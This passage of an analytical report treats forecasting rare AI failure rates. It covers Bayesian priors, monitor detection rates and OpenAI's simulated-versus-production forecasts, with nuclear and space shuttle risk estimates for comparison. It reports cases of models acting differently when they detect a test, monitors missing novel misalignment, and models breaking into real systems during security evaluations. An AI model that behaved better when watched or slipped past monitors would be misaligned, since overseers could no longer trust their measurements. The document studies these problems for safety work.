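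Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects that the main fault was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used in production, and has since corrected this. This explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, because that behaviour depends on how the model uses a browser tool.

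Later results suggest that the correction helped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated and real GPT-5.5 behaviour differed by a median factor of 1.2 on conversations from the same deployment. That figure leaves out the effect of changes in the conversations, so it does not measure the error of a full forecast. OpenAI could not feasibly do a full check of the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed its simulation so much that the forecasts were no longer comparable with the production rates.

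Finding and repairing the fault is not enough reason for a developer to drop calculator hacking from its error record, because the next simulation may have new faults. Nobody allowed for this fault in advance, and each change to the software could introduce another. The repair justifies a narrower centre for the next prior, but it is a much weaker reason to make the tail lighter, because the tail covers faults that the developer has not yet found.

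### When a shared grader cancels the detection rate

The detection rate d was a serious obstacle to judging the running example's estimate, but it matters less in OpenAI's comparison, because the same graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies. Let r_s be the true failure rate in the simulation and r_p the true rate in production. If the grader catches the same share of failures in both, then

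observed/forecast = (d · r_p)/(d · r_s) = r_p/r_s

The 20.7-fold error therefore does not depend on d, the share of calculator hacking cases that the grader catches. Both sets of replies also come from GPT-5.4, so if that model's reasoning is unusually hard to read, d should fall by about the same amount for both.

The rates themselves still depend on d. If the grader catches three cases in ten and raises no false alarms, the true rate of calculator hacking was about 117 per 100,000, and an accurate simulation would have flagged 35.2 per 100,000. A developer can use the ratio to judge its forecasting method, but not to work out how many failures went undetected.

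False alarms do not cancel. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of all replies, and failures are rare, the ratio becomes approximately

(d · r_p + f)/(d · r_s + f)

which is closer to 1 than the true ratio. Suppose d is 0.3, the true rates are 10 and 200 per 100,000, and the grader raises 5 false alarms per 100,000. The forecast is then 8 and the observed rate 65, so a 20-fold miss looks like an eightfold one. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company suspects that removing users' identifying details causes false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Such alarms would distort a comparison between the two models even with a shared grader.

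The detection rate can also differ between simulation and production if the failures differ. OpenAI tested a monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that its staff had rated as seriously misaligned, and the monitor rated 97.6% of them as serious. Staff then removed each transcript's type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of failure. The monitor still flagged 95% of the transcripts at a lower threshold, but it rated fewer than half as serious, the level at which people mainly review them.

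A developer's simulation may contain familiar failures while its deployment produces mostly unfamiliar ones. If the developer counts only cases rated serious, d would roughly halve after release, and a forecast that was too low by a factor of two would look accurate.

Another problem is that a model may recognise a simulation and behave better there, which lowers r_s, or reason less openly, which lowers d only in the simulation. There was little sign of such recognition in ordinary chat, where GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. In a later simulation of coding work, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the gap does not cleanly measure how realistic the simulation was.

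### Forecasts from less similar conversations

OpenAI could use recent conversations with its own products, but an outside evaluator or a developer entering a new market has to use data less similar to what the model will see in deployment. To measure how this affects forecasts, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in production.

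In 95% of cases the forecast was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. A lognormal with that 95% range has a σ of about 1.2, twice the value implied by GPT-5.4's median error. In the running example, this is roughly equivalent to replacing Gamma(4, 4) with the much vaguer Gamma(1, 1). After 11 detections at d = 0.3, a lognormal prior with a median of 1 per million gives an updated average of 2.77 per million if σ is 0.6 and 3.40 if it is 1.2.

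The errors were largest for failures that WildChat's short conversations rarely provoke. In six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the others. The width of a prior should therefore depend on the kind of failure. A developer with good forecasts for ordinary chat has little basis for using the same narrow prior for agents that run code or send email.

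### Extrapolating to rarer failures

All 20 rates in the GPT-5.4 table are above 2 per 100,000. The running example's estimate of 1 per million is lower than OpenAI's method can practically measure, so a developer may have to extrapolate from near misses using Jones and colleagues' line-fitting method.

If a query produces the bad behaviour with probability p, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, extreme value theory suggests that log S is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. The highest score among n deployment queries should be near the point where S = 1/n, which gives

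ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores were too low in 72%.

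The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These errors are in the probability for one worst query, which can be tiny, so they do not translate directly into errors in a failure rate. As with the GPT-5.4 forecasts, though, most of the errors were moderate and a few were enormous.

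The conditions were also favourable because test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines which way this method errs. It finds a built-in tendency to predict too much risk in the typical case, and too little when the test set lacks a rare kind of input on which the model often fails. In a later version, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the forecast into three main parts:

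forecast − outcome ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from fitting the line to only a few scores. The method treats the highest of M test scores as a 1-in-(M + 1) event, but on a logarithmic scale that score is rarer on average. The line therefore tends to be too steep, which makes the forecast too high. The curvature term arises when the true tail bends away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low.

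The occupancy term appears when a dangerous kind of input occurs in deployment but not in the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a language model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary attacks.

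Developers should not treat the tendency to over-predict as a safety margin, because it does not always hold. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, using real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They also argue that a better formula cannot solve the problem if a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones. They propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this training cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. But the method requires many scored examples of the rare inputs during training, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

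### Why catastrophic failures may be harder to forecast

The fewer sessions a developer tests, the more likely it is to miss a rare cause of failure. Suppose the true rate in the running example is 3.67 per million because one kind of request, which occurs 2.67 times per million sessions, always makes the model fail. A developer that tests 100,000 representative sessions has a 77% chance of never seeing that request. With 4 million sessions, the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000. A large test is therefore unlikely to miss such a request by chance, but it can't catch a request that nobody made until the new model was released.

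New requests seem especially likely to matter for catastrophic failures. A more capable model attracts new uses and new attackers, and may have tools its predecessor lacked. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but they acknowledge this will not help if old conversations cannot trigger the new failure.

Forecasts of common failures can also draw on the previous model's rates. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is why the naive rule did so well. For a catastrophic failure that has never occurred, the developer has neither a previous rate, the most reliable benchmark in the study, nor graded examples from deployment for checking its monitors.

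Searching for unknown kinds of failure does not fill the gap. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies (29 per million), which is well above the running example's estimate. Even that limit assumes the audit would detect any kind that appeared ten times.

The median error of 1.5 for common failures is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty about catastrophic ones. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged 34 replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the previous model. The monitor flagged none at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are representative, finding none in 54,218 is consistent with a true rate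 of up to 55 per million at 95% confidence.

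## Reactor and space shuttle estimates after real accidents

Nuclear engineers and NASA also published very low estimates of the probability of catastrophic failures, some of which then happened. Reactor meltdowns and space shuttle losses are hard to miss, so the detection rate d is close to 1, although people still disagree about which events to count.

### What reactor risk assessments predicted

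The nuclear industry estimates accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the sequences of component failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine these estimates into a core-damage frequency per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The figure is low because several safety systems would have to fail together.

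*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, compare three American assessments with the worldwide record. They count ten core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years through the end of 2011, or one per 1,500 reactor-years. The table applies the 5% conflict check to each assessment, treating its figure as exactly known.

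| Assessment | Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years | Expected in 15,000 reactor-years | First count at 5% or below | Probability of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, central estimate | 5 | 0.75 | 3 | under 0.001% |
| 1975, upper bound | 30 | 4.5 | 9 | 1.7% |
| 1990, average of five reactors | 8.9 | 1.3 | 4 | under 0.001% |
| 2008, US industry average | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | under 0.001% |

In 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it did not regard the 1975 study's numerical estimates of overall risk as reliable. A review committee had criticised the study's method. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, the 1990 assessment incorporated lessons from the accident and better techniques, and gave a higher figure than the central estimate of 1975. They attribute the later decline in estimates to safety improvements.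 Both the model and the reactors had therefore changed by 2008.

### How Fukushima changed the estimated rate

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque turn the assessments into gamma priors. They represent the 1990 estimate as Gamma(1, 10,000), which is equivalent to observing one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. For the 1975 upper bound, they use the weaker Gamma(1, 3,500). Both priors are complete distributions, unlike the partial statements used in conservative Bayesian inference.

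Combining the 1990 prior with the record to the end of 2011 gives an updated rate of roughly (1 + 10)/(10,000 + 15,000), or 4.4 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compare this with the rate before Fukushima and repeat the comparison under three other models.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima, per 10,000 reactor-years | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8% |
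| Constant rate, Gamma(1, 10,000) prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8% |
| Rate with a steady time trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3-fold |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44-fold |

Under the 1990 prior, the probability of ten or more core melts is 0.6%, so the prior fails a conflict check. Six melts would have been enough for a conflict at the 5% level. Under the weaker 1975 prior, the probability of ten or more is 12%, so that prior passes, and a conflict would have required 15 melts.

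Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticize the sampling model instead. A constant accident rate treats a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to one from 2010. In their trend model, the rate falls by about 11% a year, but accidents are still assumed to be independent. They doubt that assumption because most of the world's reactors stay in service from one year to the next, and improvements spread through them slowly.

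Their last model therefore discounts old evidence. Before adding each year's data, it multiplies the accumulated accidents and reactor-years by an estimated factor of 0.81, so an accident loses half its weight in a little over three years. A test strongly rejects a factor of 1, which would give all years equal weight. Their 2014 version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, finds that independence fails when the definition of an accident includes less serious events.

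The 44-fold increase looks too large. (The 2012 abstract calls it tenfold, but the paper's estimates differ by a factor of 44.) By 2010, the nine earlier core melts together counted for about 0.025 of a new one, so almost any accident would have caused a huge jump. If the same accident had happened in 1995, when the last two melts were more recent, the estimated rate would have risen only about 2.3-fold. The final estimate also implies 0.85 core melts a year among 433 reactors, which is hard to believe because the industry had ten in half a century.

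Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase on other grounds. Evidence of waves higher than 10 metres in the area appeared in the 1980s, but the plant's operator and regulator ignored it. If other plants have similar weaknesses, one accident is evidence about many reactors. That is a good reason to raise the estimate sharply, but it doesn't support a factor of 44 specifically.

### Which accidents count?

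The ten core melts include events at experimental reactors, and Fukushima counts as one although three of its reactors melted down. Raju leaves out experimental reactors and counts Fukushima as three, which gives eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Another list cited by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque has 67 nuclear accidents, many without a core melt. WISE International counts four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, because it includes only accidents at the top level of the international severity scale.

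*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) finds no authoritative, comprehensive public record of nuclear accidents. It uses a reconstructed data set to estimate a 14% chance of at least one accident at the top level of the severity scale in five years, and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above. Even highly visible accidents therefore need to be defined before they are counted.

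Analysts can misinterpret a correct accident count. Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper article divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied the rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years, and concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. The result, about 1.2, is an expected number of accidents, which under a Poisson model corresponds to a 71% chance of at least one.

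Raju calculates the probability that the true rate of core melts is as low as a manufacturer claims. He starts from a flat prior, which gives the manufacturer's estimate no weight of its own. For the EPR, a French design with a claimed rate of about 7 core melts per 10 million reactor-years, the probability is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as a single event raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. At the claimed rate, the probability of even one core melt in the whole record would be only 1.1%, so a single accident would conflict with the claim at the 5% level.

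Most critics of this conclusion would object to the pooling, because the accidents happened at older reactors of other designs. Raju responds with a model in which safety improves exponentially as the industry gains experience, and still finds a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the EPR. But he caps the total improvement at a factor of 50, while an EPR that met its claimed rate would be about 740 times as safe as the average reactor in his record, so the result largely follows from the cap. The accidents are strong evidence against risk assessment as it was applied to the older reactors, and a reason to distrust the same method when a manufacturer applies it to a new one, but they are much weaker evidence about the new reactor's actual rate.

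The verdict on the American assessments also depends on which events and reactors are counted. The table gives the probability of at least as many core melts as were observed.

| What the analyst counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Under the 1990 estimate | Under the 2008 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten events | 10 | 15,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Pressurised and boiling water reactors, Fukushima once | 3 | 15,000 | 15% | 0.4% |
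| The same reactor types, Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 1.2% | 0.002% |
| All types after 1989, Fukushima once | 1 | 10,200 | 60% | 18% |
| All types after 1989, Fukushima as three | 3 | 10,200 | 6% | 0.1% |

The 1990 estimate no longer conflicts with the accident count if the count includes only the reactor types used commercially in the United States and Fukushima counts once. The rows for those types still use the operating time of all reactors, so their probabilities are somewhat too high. The 2008 estimate also no longer conflicts with the count if the count starts after 1989, but this start date is favourable because it leaves out an accident in East Germany that happened just before it.

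Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* provides independent support for separating the eras. It reports that accidents per reactor became much less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986 and have stayed at roughly the same level since. This is a single drop, whereas Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's trend model assumes a steady decline.

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the reactors also contributes operating time. This is right for predicting how many reactors will be damaged but wrong for a test that assumes independent accidents, since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

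Splitting the accident record into comparable groups leaves few accidents in each. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) therefore estimates core-damage frequency from precursors, which are less serious events that could have led to core damage, focusing on second-generation Western plants. Precursors provide more data on similar reactors, but the researchers must also estimate how likely each one was to become an accident.

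### Checking an industry prior at one plant

Component failures are common enough that analysts can routinely check a prior against them. The NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823) applies the prior predictive check to a single plant, using the upper tail probability for a surprisingly high count and the lower tail probability for a surprisingly low one. If the probability is very small, analysts have reason to question whether the industry prior applies to that plant.

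Suppose the industry prior for a pump's failure rate is Gamma(2, 20), which averages one failure in ten years, and a plant records three failures in five years. Under this prior, the probability of three or more failures in five years is 2.7%, so the plant's record conflicts with the prior at the 5% level. An analyst who ignored the conflict would report an updated rate of 0.2 failures a year, a third of the plant's observed rate of 0.6.

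The industry figure may still be a good average. An industry prior describes how failure rates vary between plants, and this plant may be poorly maintained or use the pump in an unusual way. The analyst should look for such a cause before choosing a wider prior or relying on the plant's own data.

Guidance for industry data still includes this check. O'Reilly's *Generic Failure Data* reproduces failure rates from a 2021 Idaho National Laboratory report, along with the report's caution that analysts should check the prior against plant data before combining them.

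### The shuttle before and after Challenger

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

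Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence for the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight, because a run that long would occur 79% of the time even at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers' rate, so a single loss contradicted the managers' estimate even at a cut-off of 0.1%.

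The engineers had already given a different estimate, so an observer could also compare the two figures directly. Losing a shuttle on the 25th flight after 24 successes is nearly 800 times as probable at the engineers' rate as at the managers'. Someone who had been 99% confident in the managers' figure and 1% confident in the engineers' should have lowered their confidence in the managers' figure to 11%.

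NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The probability of two or more losses in that many missions is 39% at the engineers' rate and about 1 in a million at the managers'.

On flights before the first loss, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the solid rocket boosters. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats a near miss as proof that its safeguards work.

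### How much weight should older rockets have?

NASA also had failure data from similar rockets. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA disregarded the data because those rockets carried no crew, and argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

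A power prior would have let NASA discount the older rockets without ignoring them. A weight of 10%, for example, counts them as 12.1 failures in 290 flights. Each shuttle flight used two boosters, so one booster had failed in 50 uses after the Challenger accident, and one in 270 by the end of the programme. The table adds these figures to the weighted record.

| Weight on older rockets | Estimated failure rate per booster after Challenger | Estimate at the end of the programme |
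|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

After Challenger, the weight given to the older rockets' record hardly matters, because every weight leads to an estimate at least 2,000 times the managers' figure, but by the end of the shuttle program it matters a great deal. At full weight, the older record implies about 11 booster failures in 270 uses, and the probability of seeing at most one is about 1 in 8,000. The older record was therefore too pessimistic about the shuttle's boosters, though the managers' figure was too optimistic by much more.

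Engineers also redesigned the boosters. Greenhalgh, in *Use of System Safety Risk Assessments for the Space Shuttle*, describes an extensive hazard analysis before the redesigned motor first flew in 1988, and further improvements afterward. No booster failed in the 220 uses after Challenger. The counts alone are weak evidence that the redesign helped, because a single failure among 270 uses would fall in the first 50 by chance 19% of the time. The main evidence is that the engineers found and corrected the fault in the joint. The redesign did not address the insulating foam that fatally damaged Columbia.

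A National Academies committee advising NASA strongly recommended that analysts document a rationale for each failure probability, including facts that point to a higher one, such as the long-run failure rate of solid rocket motors. *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, an opinion article in The Scientist, criticized NASA and the boosters' manufacturer for not rethinking risk assessment enough.

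### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactors operate for decades, and the redesigned boosters flew for more than twenty years, whereas OpenAI released both GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. If the developer in the running example replaced its model three times during its 10 million sessions, each version would have only 2.5 million. At d = 0.3, a version would then need four detections to contradict the Gamma(4, 4) estimate at the 5% level. If the true rate were 3.67 per million throughout, a given version would reach that threshold only 30% of the time. The pooled count would reach its own threshold 86% of the time, but pooling helps only if the versions fail at similar rates.

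AI systems accumulate far more exposure than reactors do. At the rate claimed for the EPR, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one core melt about every 3,500 years, so regulators can't wait for accidents to confirm the estimate. A developer that forecasts one failure per million sessions can test the forecast much sooner, but the same exposure lets harm accumulate quickly if the forecast is wrong.

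The largest difference is that AI failures can go undetected. One lost shuttle settled the argument between NASA's engineers and managers because everyone knew there had been exactly one. If an AI developer detects one serious failure at d = 0.3, it may have missed several more. Near misses are also harder to use, because a developer will often have no physical trace to examine when a model almost causes harm, whereas NASA could inspect the O-rings after a flight.

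## How many detected failures should overturn the estimate

The number of detected failures that should overturn an AI developer's estimate depends on the developer's view of prior-data conflict, the assumed detection rate and the harm each failure does.

### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the smallest detected count in 10 million sessions that overturns the Gamma(4, 4) estimate. In the last column, detection rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. Each view has its own criterion:

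- The conflict check rejects the estimate when the upper-tail probability reaches the cut-off.
- The limit rule applies when the updated average exceeds 2 failures per million.
- The mixture rejects the estimate when the wide component, with a mean of 10 per million, becomes more probable than the estimate.
- The set of priors has means from 0.5 to 2 per million and strengths from 1 to 8 million sessions. A cautious developer acts when any prior in the set gives an updated average above 2, and a reluctant one waits until all of them do.
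- The conservative assessor starts with 90% confidence that the rate is below 1 per million, and gives up when worst-case confidence in a rate of at most 2 falls below 50%.

| View and setting | d = 1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.1 | d uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict check, 5% | 22 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Conflict check, 1% | 29 | 11 | 6 | 24 |
| Limit of 2, gamma prior | 25 | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| Limit of 2, polynomial-tailed prior | 22 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
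| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Mixture, w = 0.1 | 33 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| Mixture, w = 0.01 | 43 | 16 | 8 | 39 |
| Set of priors, any average above 2 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Set of priors, all averages above 2 | 33 | 19 | 15 | 32 |
| Conservative, rate at least 0.001 per million | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative, rate at least 0.5 per million | 13 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

At d = 0.3, the 5% check, the polynomial-tailed prior and an undecided mixture all give a threshold of eight failures, so the views disagree less than their advocates' arguments suggest. The settings within a view often matter more than the choice of view. For example, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.01 doubles the mixture's threshold to 16.

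For the conservative assessor with the lower floor, however, three detections are enough to overturn the claim that the rate is at most 2 per million, even if the monitors catch every failure. That is fewer than the ten failures the developer forecast. The rule can justify demanding more evidence before release, but it works poorly as an alarm afterwards.

When d is uncertain, the set of priors gives almost no guidance on when to act, because the threshold is 5 detections under one prior and 32 under another.

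### Deriving the limit from costs

The limit of 2 per million has been arbitrary so far, but a developer can derive one from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Suppose it must decide whether to run the model for another N million sessions. Each failure does harm c, and withdrawing the model for that period loses benefits worth B, measured in the same units. The expected harm from continuing is c · N · E(λ | x), so the developer should withdraw the model if

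E(λ | x) > B/(c · N)

The right-hand side is the limit, L. If N is 10, a limit of 2 per million means that the developer considers the lost benefits as bad as 20 serious failures. With the gamma prior, the rule becomes

x > L · (b + nd) − a

which is x > 7L − 4 in the running example at d = 0.3. Undetected failures do as much harm as detected ones, and the rule counts them because λ is the true rate.

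This version assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of failures. A developer may instead want to classify the model as safe or unsafe, for instance because a regulator permits rates up to 2 per million and forbids anything higher. Let R be the cost of continuing with an unsafe model divided by the cost of withdrawing a safe one. The developer should then withdraw the model when

P(λ > 2 | x) > 1/(1 + R)

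| Cost ratio R | Withdraw if P(λ > 2) exceeds | d = 1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.1 | d uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 18 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 13 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If continuing with an unsafe model is R = 100 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, three detections at d = 0.3 justify withdrawal, even though the developer forecast three. At d = 0.1, even zero detections do not justify continuing. By the same rule, the developer should not have released the model, because the Gamma(4, 4) prior already gave a 4.2% probability to rates above 2 per million. The rule justifies release only if R is below about 23. Anyone who proposes a very low threshold after release should therefore check whether the same R would have justified the release.

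The losses from a wrong decision are hard to measure, and the developer bears only part of them. It loses revenue if it withdraws a safe model, but the public may suffer most of the harm from an unsafe one. A developer that counts only its own losses will set L too high. Regulators could reasonably ask developers to publish the value of R they used to set their threshold, since a stated ratio is easier to criticise than a judgement that the risk is acceptable.

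When d is uncertain, the rule can also have the perverse result that detecting more failures favors keeping the model running. The probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million rises to 5.7% after 7 detections, then falls to 2.5% after 13 as the developer becomes convinced that its monitors catch everything. With R = 20, the developer would withdraw the model after 9 detections but keep it running after 10. The developer can avoid this by measuring d separately or by not letting the count change its beliefs about d.

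### Acting before a conflict is established

A developer may need to act before a conflict check can show whether the failure count conflicts with the forecast. If monitors detect each failure with probability d, an average of x/d failures have occurred by the time they find x. Reaching the 5% threshold of eight detected failures at d = 0.3 therefore takes about 27 serious failures on average, whatever the true rate. The developer can wait if a failure means an embarrassing reply, but waiting for statistical significance would be indefensible if it means a break-in at a hospital.

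The pre-release estimate also doesn't cover how severe failures will be, only how often they will happen. Suppose the first few failures are twice as harmful as the developer assumed. The developer's limit on the failure rate then falls from 2 to 1 per million, and the threshold at d = 0.3 falls from 11 detections to 4. Four or more detections have a 35% probability under the estimate, so the developer could rightly withdraw a model whose failure rate it had forecast accurately.

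Withdrawal is rarely the only option. If a restriction prevents a share r of failures and costs B_r, it is worth imposing when the updated average exceeds B_r/(r · c · N). Suppose disabling one tool would prevent 80% of failures at a fifth of the cost of withdrawal. The limit for disabling the tool is then a quarter of the limit for withdrawal, or 0.5 per million, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify it. At d = 0.3, the updated average is 0.57 per million even with no detections, so the developer should disable the tool from the start.

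Anthropic acted before its analysis was complete. After disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, it described changes to its security and training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), while its own in-depth study was still under way and METR's independent review was being planned. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer that already knows about a behaviour can fix the conditions that made it dangerous without waiting for a surprising number of failures.

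### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time from a baseline where d is 0.3 and the estimate is Gamma(4, 4). Strength is the number of fully observed sessions, in millions, that the estimate is treated as equivalent to. The average stays at 1 per million when strength changes.

| Assumption varied | Values | Rule | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | Mixture, w = 0.1 | 6, 12, 33 |
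| Strength of the estimate | 1, 4, 40 | Conflict check, 5% | 11, 8, 7 |
| Strength of the estimate | 1, 4, 40 | Mixture, w = 0.1 | 17, 12, 10 |
| Strength of the estimate | 1, 4, 40 | Limit of 2, gamma prior | 8, 11, 47 |
| Prior doubt, w | 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 | Mixture | 8, 12, 16 |
| Cost ratio, R | 1, 10, 100 | Probability of a rate above 2 | 11, 6, 3 |

The detection rate has a large effect on the threshold under every rule. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the thresholds for the 5% check and the mixture by more than five. Developers can also improve this assumption more easily than the others, since even a fairly small test with planted failures removes most of the uncertainty about it.

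A stronger estimate takes fewer detections to contradict, but more detections to push the updated average above the limit. With a strength of 40 million sessions, seven detections are enough for a conflict at the 5% level, but with the gamma prior, the updated average would not exceed 2 per million until the 47th detection.

A developer gains by exaggerating the strength of its tests if it is judged only by the limit rule, and by understating it if judged only by the conflict check. Requiring the developer to respond to whichever threshold comes first removes most of this incentive, because the trigger is then 8, 8 or 7 detections for strengths of 1, 4 and 40. After a conflict, the developer should at least stop using the original prior as reassurance that the limit has not been reached.

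The threshold depends only weakly on w, the prior doubt about the estimate. Each detection beyond about ten multiplies the odds against the estimate by nearly two, so a tenfold difference in prior odds changes the threshold by only three or four detections. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, one actual rate in 20 was about 20 times its forecast, and five in 20 were more than double. If these shares are a rough guide, w should lie between 0.05 and 0.25, which gives a threshold of 10 to 13 detections at d = 0.3. Forecasts of rarer failures probably deserve more doubt, and therefore a lower threshold.

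For the running example, a reasonable policy would be to reopen the assessment at 8 detections and stop relying on the estimate at about 12. This holds only if the developer has good evidence that d is close to 0.3 and the failures are no worse than it expected. Serious harm can justify restricting or withdrawing the model well before 8 detections, but the developer should then give the harm as its reason and not claim that the forecast has failed.

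### Fixing the thresholds before release

After seeing 12 detections, a developer can still defend its estimate by deciding that its monitors catch every failure or by lowering w to 0.01. Neither assumption is absurd, so outsiders cannot easily tell an honest revision from an excuse.

Before release, the developer should therefore publish the values of d and w, the limit, its definition of a failure, its rule for counting sessions and its planned response. It could allow for later changes in d by committing to a schedule of tests with planted failures and a formula for recalculating the thresholds from the results. If a test showed that d had fallen from 0.3 to 0.15, for example, the 5% threshold would fall from 8 detections to 5.

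It should also publish a threshold for each level of exposure. With a limit of 2 per million and d = 0.3, the gamma prior gives

x > 4 + 0.6n

where n is millions of sessions. Six detections in the first 2.5 million sessions would be enough, so the developer would not have to wait for the full 10 million. This rule refers to the current updated average, which means the same thing however often the developer looks. A p-value threshold would need an adjustment for repeated checks.

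A fixed threshold will sometimes force a response that looks unnecessary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even then, because they will be tempted to rationalise when they are rushing to release a model. He accepts that a company must be able to loosen a rule on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for changing rules, especially in response to a pending event.

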